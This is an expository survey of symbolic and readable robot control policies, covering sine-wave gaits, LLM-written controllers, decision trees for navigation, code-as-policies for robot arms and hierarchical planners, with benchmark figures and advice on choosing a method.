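Camera images contain no named variables. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models control robots, and its results suggest how useful named measurements are. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 32 percent of its attempts at ten robot-arm tasks when it had a cursor that reported the object under it and that object's distance, compared with 6 percent without the cursor. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made little difference. A symbolic policy could use the cursor's output directly, but another component, usually a neural network, has to recognise the object.

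Trials on a real robot take a lot of time and labor. DSP's search for Hopper formulas took 400,000 episodes. At 20 seconds each, these would take 93 days without a break, and someone would have to pick the robot up after every fall. ESPL's limit of 3,000 episodes would take about 17 hours. Researchers therefore usually search in simulation and risk finding a policy that works only there.

### Walking with short formulas

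Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, asked how much of this complexity walking really needs. Their policy is open-loop, meaning that it uses no sensor readings. Each joint simply follows a wave:

desired angle = a × sin(θ + φ) + b

Each joint has its own amplitude a, phase shift φ and offset b, but all joints share the two speeds at which the phase θ advances. One speed applies while the sine is positive, when the leg swings, and the other while it is negative, when the foot is meant to push against the ground. With speeds of 20 and 10 radians per second, for example, the swing lasts 0.16 seconds and the push 0.31. The policy relies on this timing to handle contact with the ground and does not detect it. An optimiser tries sets of these numbers and moves its search towards those with the highest return.

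On five simulated robots, including Hopper and HalfCheetah, the waves did about as well as PPO but less well than SAC, the strongest neural method in the comparison. SAC's policies had on average 27,000 times as many parameters as the waves. Training on HalfCheetah with an ordinary processor took 80 minutes for SAC and two minutes for the waves.

The comparison changed on a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with springs in its eight joints:

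| Average speed (metres per second) | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Waves, fewer than 25 parameters | 0.55 | 0.36 |

SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands, which made the real robot move jerkily. Raffin and colleagues deliberately trained it without the usual remedies, such as randomizing the simulated physics. The result shows that a simple policy can need less of this extra work, but it doesn't rule out that a neural policy could make this robot walk.

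The waves don't use sensors, so noisy or broken sensors had no effect on them. But they also can't respond to random pushes, which lowered their performance, or steer around an obstacle. The results are therefore strong evidence that steady forward walking needs only a short formula, but little evidence about walking on rough ground. The natural next step is to use linear formulas over the sensor readings, and Raffin and colleagues point to earlier work that trained such formulas to produce walking.

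### The largest walking robots with symbolic policies

*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* reaches a more realistic robot, a simulated Unitree A1, with programs that do use sensors. For each program that a language model writes, a separate optimiser tries 100 rounds of adjustments to the numbers. The tuning mattered more as the robots became more complex:

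| Task | Return without tuning | Return with tuning | State variables | Motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 533 | 591 | 2 | 1 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 | 8 | 2 |
| Cheetah | 159 | 252 | 18 | 6 |
| Quadruped | 62 | 181 | 36 | 12 |
| Unitree A1 | 34 | 153 | 36 | 12 |

The maximum return is 1,000 in every task, but a walking robot would have to average 10 metres per second to reach it. The A1 walked backwards, as intended, at about 1.5 metres per second. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* compares its programs only with untuned ones, so it is unclear how much more return a neural policy would get.

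All the programs have fewer than 35 lines, yet they are surprisingly easy to misread. The ball-in-cup program twice checks whether an absolute value is greater than a negative number, which is always true. The quadruped program appears to choose among three poses according to how upright the robot is. But it uses the first pose whenever the measure of uprightness is below 1.131, and in this simulator the measure never exceeds 1. Apart from a little random noise, the program comes down to this:

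```
pose = 12 fixed numbers
if last sensor value < -0.275:      command = -1.29 × pose
else if last sensor value > 1.442:  command = -1.893 × pose
else:                               command = pose
```

The robot moves at 1.8 metres per second by switching between a pose and its opposite. This is almost as simple as the waves, and uses a single sensor reading to time the switches.

The A1 program has a worse problem because its names are wrong. Its opening comment describes the first 19 inputs as positions and angles, but the code uses inputs 13 to 24 as joint velocities, so seven of the 12 "velocities" are something else. Two other comments label the same group of joints differently, first as hips and later as knees. The program also adds offsets such as −27.7 to the joint angles. If these are in radians, that is more than four full turns, so the robot's joint limits probably determine much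 of its movement. A reader who trusted the comments would misunderstand how the robot walks.

Berman and colleagues also had language models write Python controllers for walking robots. Speed is the main practical reason to have a model write a program instead of controlling the robot directly. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands per second, while the models could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Several models wrote controllers that balanced a simulated Unitree Go2, which also has 12 joints, for nearly two seconds. On the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, no model's controller ever got the robot to stand up from a collapsed position, although newer models were better at keeping it balanced when it started upright.

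Twelve motors therefore appear to be about the limit so far for a sensor-based symbolic policy that controls the joints of a realistic simulated robot. Fransen and colleagues simulated a walker with 128 legs and 256 motors, but it moves in only two dimensions, and its legs all share one pair of formulas. On hardware, the largest comparable example is probably the eight-joint quadruped, whose policy doesn't use sensors. Symbolic policies have controlled more complicated real machines, but only when other software turned their decisions into joint movements.

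### Trees and programs for mobile robots

A wheeled robot is a much easier case, because the policy can choose among a few combinations of speed and turning and leave the motors to a standard controller. *MSVIPER* (Roth, Liang and colleagues, 2022) copies neural navigation policies into decision trees for such robots. It builds on VIPER, which collects its training examples in one environment, but uses several environments of increasing difficulty so that the training examples include rare but important situations. An earlier system, *XAI-N*, also turned a navigation policy into a tree and then edited the tree.

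| Task | Neural network | VIPER tree | MSVIPER tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid people and obstacles | 0.29 | 0.23 (2,651 nodes) | 0.30 (411 nodes) |
| Find and follow a person in a warehouse | 0.464 | 0.097 (2,073 nodes) | 0.19 (1,681 nodes) |

The figures are average rewards per step in simulation. In the obstacle task, the smaller tree did as well as the network. In the warehouse, where the robot has to leave a room, search for a person in a white shirt and keep up with them, even the better tree's reward was less than half the network's.

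A tree with 411 nodes is too large to read at a glance, but software can search it for a known fault. A common fault in crowds is freezing, where the robot stops to avoid a collision and never moves again. Because each leaf of a tree applies to a known range of inputs, Roth and colleagues could find every leaf that stopped the robot when nearby obstacles were stationary, and change its action to a turn. With one 319-node tree, the robot froze in every trial, and changing 12 nodes reduced freezing to 5 percent of trials. Changing 11 nodes in a 1,429-node tree reduced the share of time the robot spent swinging left and right from 96 to 6 percent. For uneven ground outdoors, a tree of only 17 nodes was enough, and changing two of them reduced this swinging by 17 percent.

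These repairs needed no retraining, which is an advantage over a network. However, not all the trees froze before editing, so copying the network may have caused the fault that the editing removed. Roth and colleagues also ran their trees on real robots, using a Jackal and a Turtlebot indoors among people and a Husky outdoors. The trees performed much like the original network. The method works only if the robot has a fixed list of actions and its state is a list of numbers.

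Programs for mobile robots can be simpler still. In one test by Berman and colleagues, a language model received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all the movement commands for a simulated four-legged robot in advance, while a neural policy controlled the walking. Most models did poorly at first but improved after a few practice runs, and Mythos Preview needed only one. On a longer, harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs.

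Such a list is about as readable as a policy can be, but a robot following it can't correct its errors. If the robot turns 5 degrees too far and then walks 10 metres, it ends up almost 90 centimetres to one side. A longer course has more turns, and each error has more distance over which to grow.

### Programs for robot arms

Robot arms have attracted most of the recent work on control programs, usually under the name "code as policies". A language model writes a program that calls ready-made functions for seeing and moving. A made-up example:

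```
plug = find("charger plug")
move gripper 10 cm above plug
lower gripper, close gripper
if gripper is empty:  open gripper, start again
```

A person can follow these four lines, but they leave out most of what the robot does. The function "find" is usually a neural network, and "move" must calculate the angle of every joint. *CaP-X* (2026), a benchmark for such programs, notes that earlier systems often relied on powerful functions designed by people, which makes it hard to tell how much the language model contributed. With more basic functions, a model could still do much better by revising its program over several rounds based on the results.

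*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) reports the strongest results for programs that run without a person or a language model. A language model developed one program for each of eight tasks on a real robot with two arms, including inserting a charger and handing a shoe from one arm to the other. During development, people could reset the scene at most ten times per task, not counting resets for demonstrations. Over 30 trials per task, the finished programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92 percent) and took between one and just over two minutes on average.

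The same work compares different ways of developing the charger program:

| Help available to the language model | Success in 30 trials | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60% | 5.9 hours |
| The same, plus videos of human hands | 73% | 3.8 hours |
| Advice and guided movements of the robot's own arms, on request | 87% | 3.7 hours |
| The same advice and movements, all at the start | 53% | 7.2 hours |
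| Movements first, then practice only in simulation | 0% | 3.5 hours |
| Advice, movements and simulation, all on request | 100% | 2.6 hours |

Each row describes a single development run, so a repeat could change the order. But the failure of the program developed in simulation has a clear explanation. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera worked at close range, where the real one has blind spots. The model adjusted its code to these readings, and on the real robot the program couldn't even grasp the plug. Readable code didn't prevent this, because the faulty assumption was about the camera's readings.

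A program that runs alone has to anticipate everything that might go wrong. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, compared such programs with choosing each action during the task. They gave the language models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tools written in code, such as one that picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere, and tested both approaches on five simulated tasks, with five attempts per task. Programs written in advance succeeded in 24 percent of attempts. When the models looked at the scene after each tool had finished and then chose the next one, they succeeded in 56 percent.

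Half of this gap comes from one task, swapping blocks, in which the programs succeeded in one of ten attempts and the step-by-step choices in nine. On the other four tasks, the programs succeeded 28 percent of the time and the step-by-step choices 48 percent. The programs in *ACE-CaP-0* did far better than those of Ge and colleagues, probably because the model could revise them over hours of real trials, but the tasks and robots were also different.

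Keeping the model in control makes the robot slower and its choices harder to inspect. Ge and colleagues write the movements in readable code and use a neural network to choose between them. Someone can check how the robot will pick up a block, but not when it will decide to. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* adds that a language model in control may be less reliable than established robot software, which matters most where safety is at stake.

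Letting a language model control a robot's movements directly can work better than conventional control software or having the model choose from ready-made movements. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small test with a two-armed robot, in which GPT-6 Astra picked out the right object in 90 percent of attempts when it controlled the arms directly from camera images, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. When the model worked from text descriptions and had to choose among ready-made movements, it succeeded in only 25 percent of attempts, even though the test was easier. A list of named movements is readable, but it can leave out details that the task depends on.

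Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers a combination of code and live control. Each model practised every task five times on a simulated G1 humanoid and could keep only the notes and code it had written, which it then used in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes, and succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. The model was still active during the scored episodes, so the saved code is only part of the policy and the scores don't show what the programs could do alone.

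### Readable rules above neural skills

The most common compromise works the other way round. Symbolic rules or a symbolic planner decide what to do next, and neural networks carry out each step. NEXUS does this in Atari games, while BlendRL mixes the two at every moment. For a robot, the upper level might look like this:

```
if the cup is in the gripper:    run skill "place on shelf"
else if the cup is visible:      run skill "grasp cup"
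else:                            run skill "search"
```

This deals with several of the scaling problems. The rules use two predicates instead of hundreds of inputs and choose among three skills instead of setting 20 motors. The networks handle smooth movement and contact.

People can read the robot's plan, but not how it grasps a cup, how hard it squeezes or why it sometimes misses. The predicates are usually partly unreadable too, because a neural network decides, for example, whether the cup is visible. If each skill works 95 percent of the time and a task takes ten of them, the robot completes the task only about 60 percent of the time, even if its plan is always correct.

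In some systems, only the instruction is symbolic. The inspection robot that Hatanaka and colleagues simulated follows instructions in temporal logic, such as "eventually read the meter, and after that eventually check the valve for rust". One network converts the formula into numbers, another processes the camera image, and a third combines their outputs into an action. A reader can understand the instruction and see which part remains to be done, but not how the robot will carry it out. For example, a reader can know that the robot still has to check the valve but not which way it will go.

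A fixed plan can also fail because its symbols are too coarse. "The cup is on the table" may be true even when the cup is too close to a wall for the gripper to fit. Some of the systems that Ugur and colleagues review handle this by planning on two levels. A symbolic planner proposes a sequence of skills, and a neural network looks for workable details, such as a grip position, for each skill. If it finds none, the planner proposes a different sequence, perhaps one that first pulls the cup away from the wall. The sequence remains readable, but the reason the planner rejected an earlier one may lie in the network.

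### Choosing a method

The number of inputs and motors on a robot considerably narrows the choice of method. The boundaries below are rough because there are few published results for each kind of robot.

| Inputs | Motors | Method to try | What a proof could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10, all named | 1 or 2 | A short equation, or a small tree if the commands come from a fixed list | The motion itself, at least near a resting point or for a few seconds |
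| Up to about 40, all named | A standard controller drives them | A tree copied from a network with repeated queries | Which command the tree gives for any range of inputs |
| Up to about 40, all named | 3 to 12 | Waves for steady walking; otherwise equations or a program with tuned numbers | Limits on the commands, but probably not whether the robot stays upright |
| Any number, in repeated groups | Many similar limbs | One set of formulas that all limbs share | The same limits, checked once for all limbs |
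| Hundreds | Many, with different functions | Symbolic rules that choose among neural skills | The order of the skills, if each does what its name promises |
| Camera images | One or two arms | A program that calls functions for seeing and moving | The program's logic, if the functions work correctly |

For any robot, it makes sense to try a linear formula or a set of waves first. Both take minutes to train in simulation, and if either works well enough, a longer search for a tree or program would add little.

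If a robot's behaviour must be proved correct, the engineer should write down exactly what the proof has to show before choosing a method. Suppose a delivery robot must never hit a standing person. If a decision tree controls the robot, software can prove that the tree always commands a stop when an obstacle is less than 30 centimetres ahead. But a robot that travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop, and a sensor delay of a tenth of a second adds another 10. The robot would therefore need 35 centimetres, and would still hit the person even though the tree passed the check.
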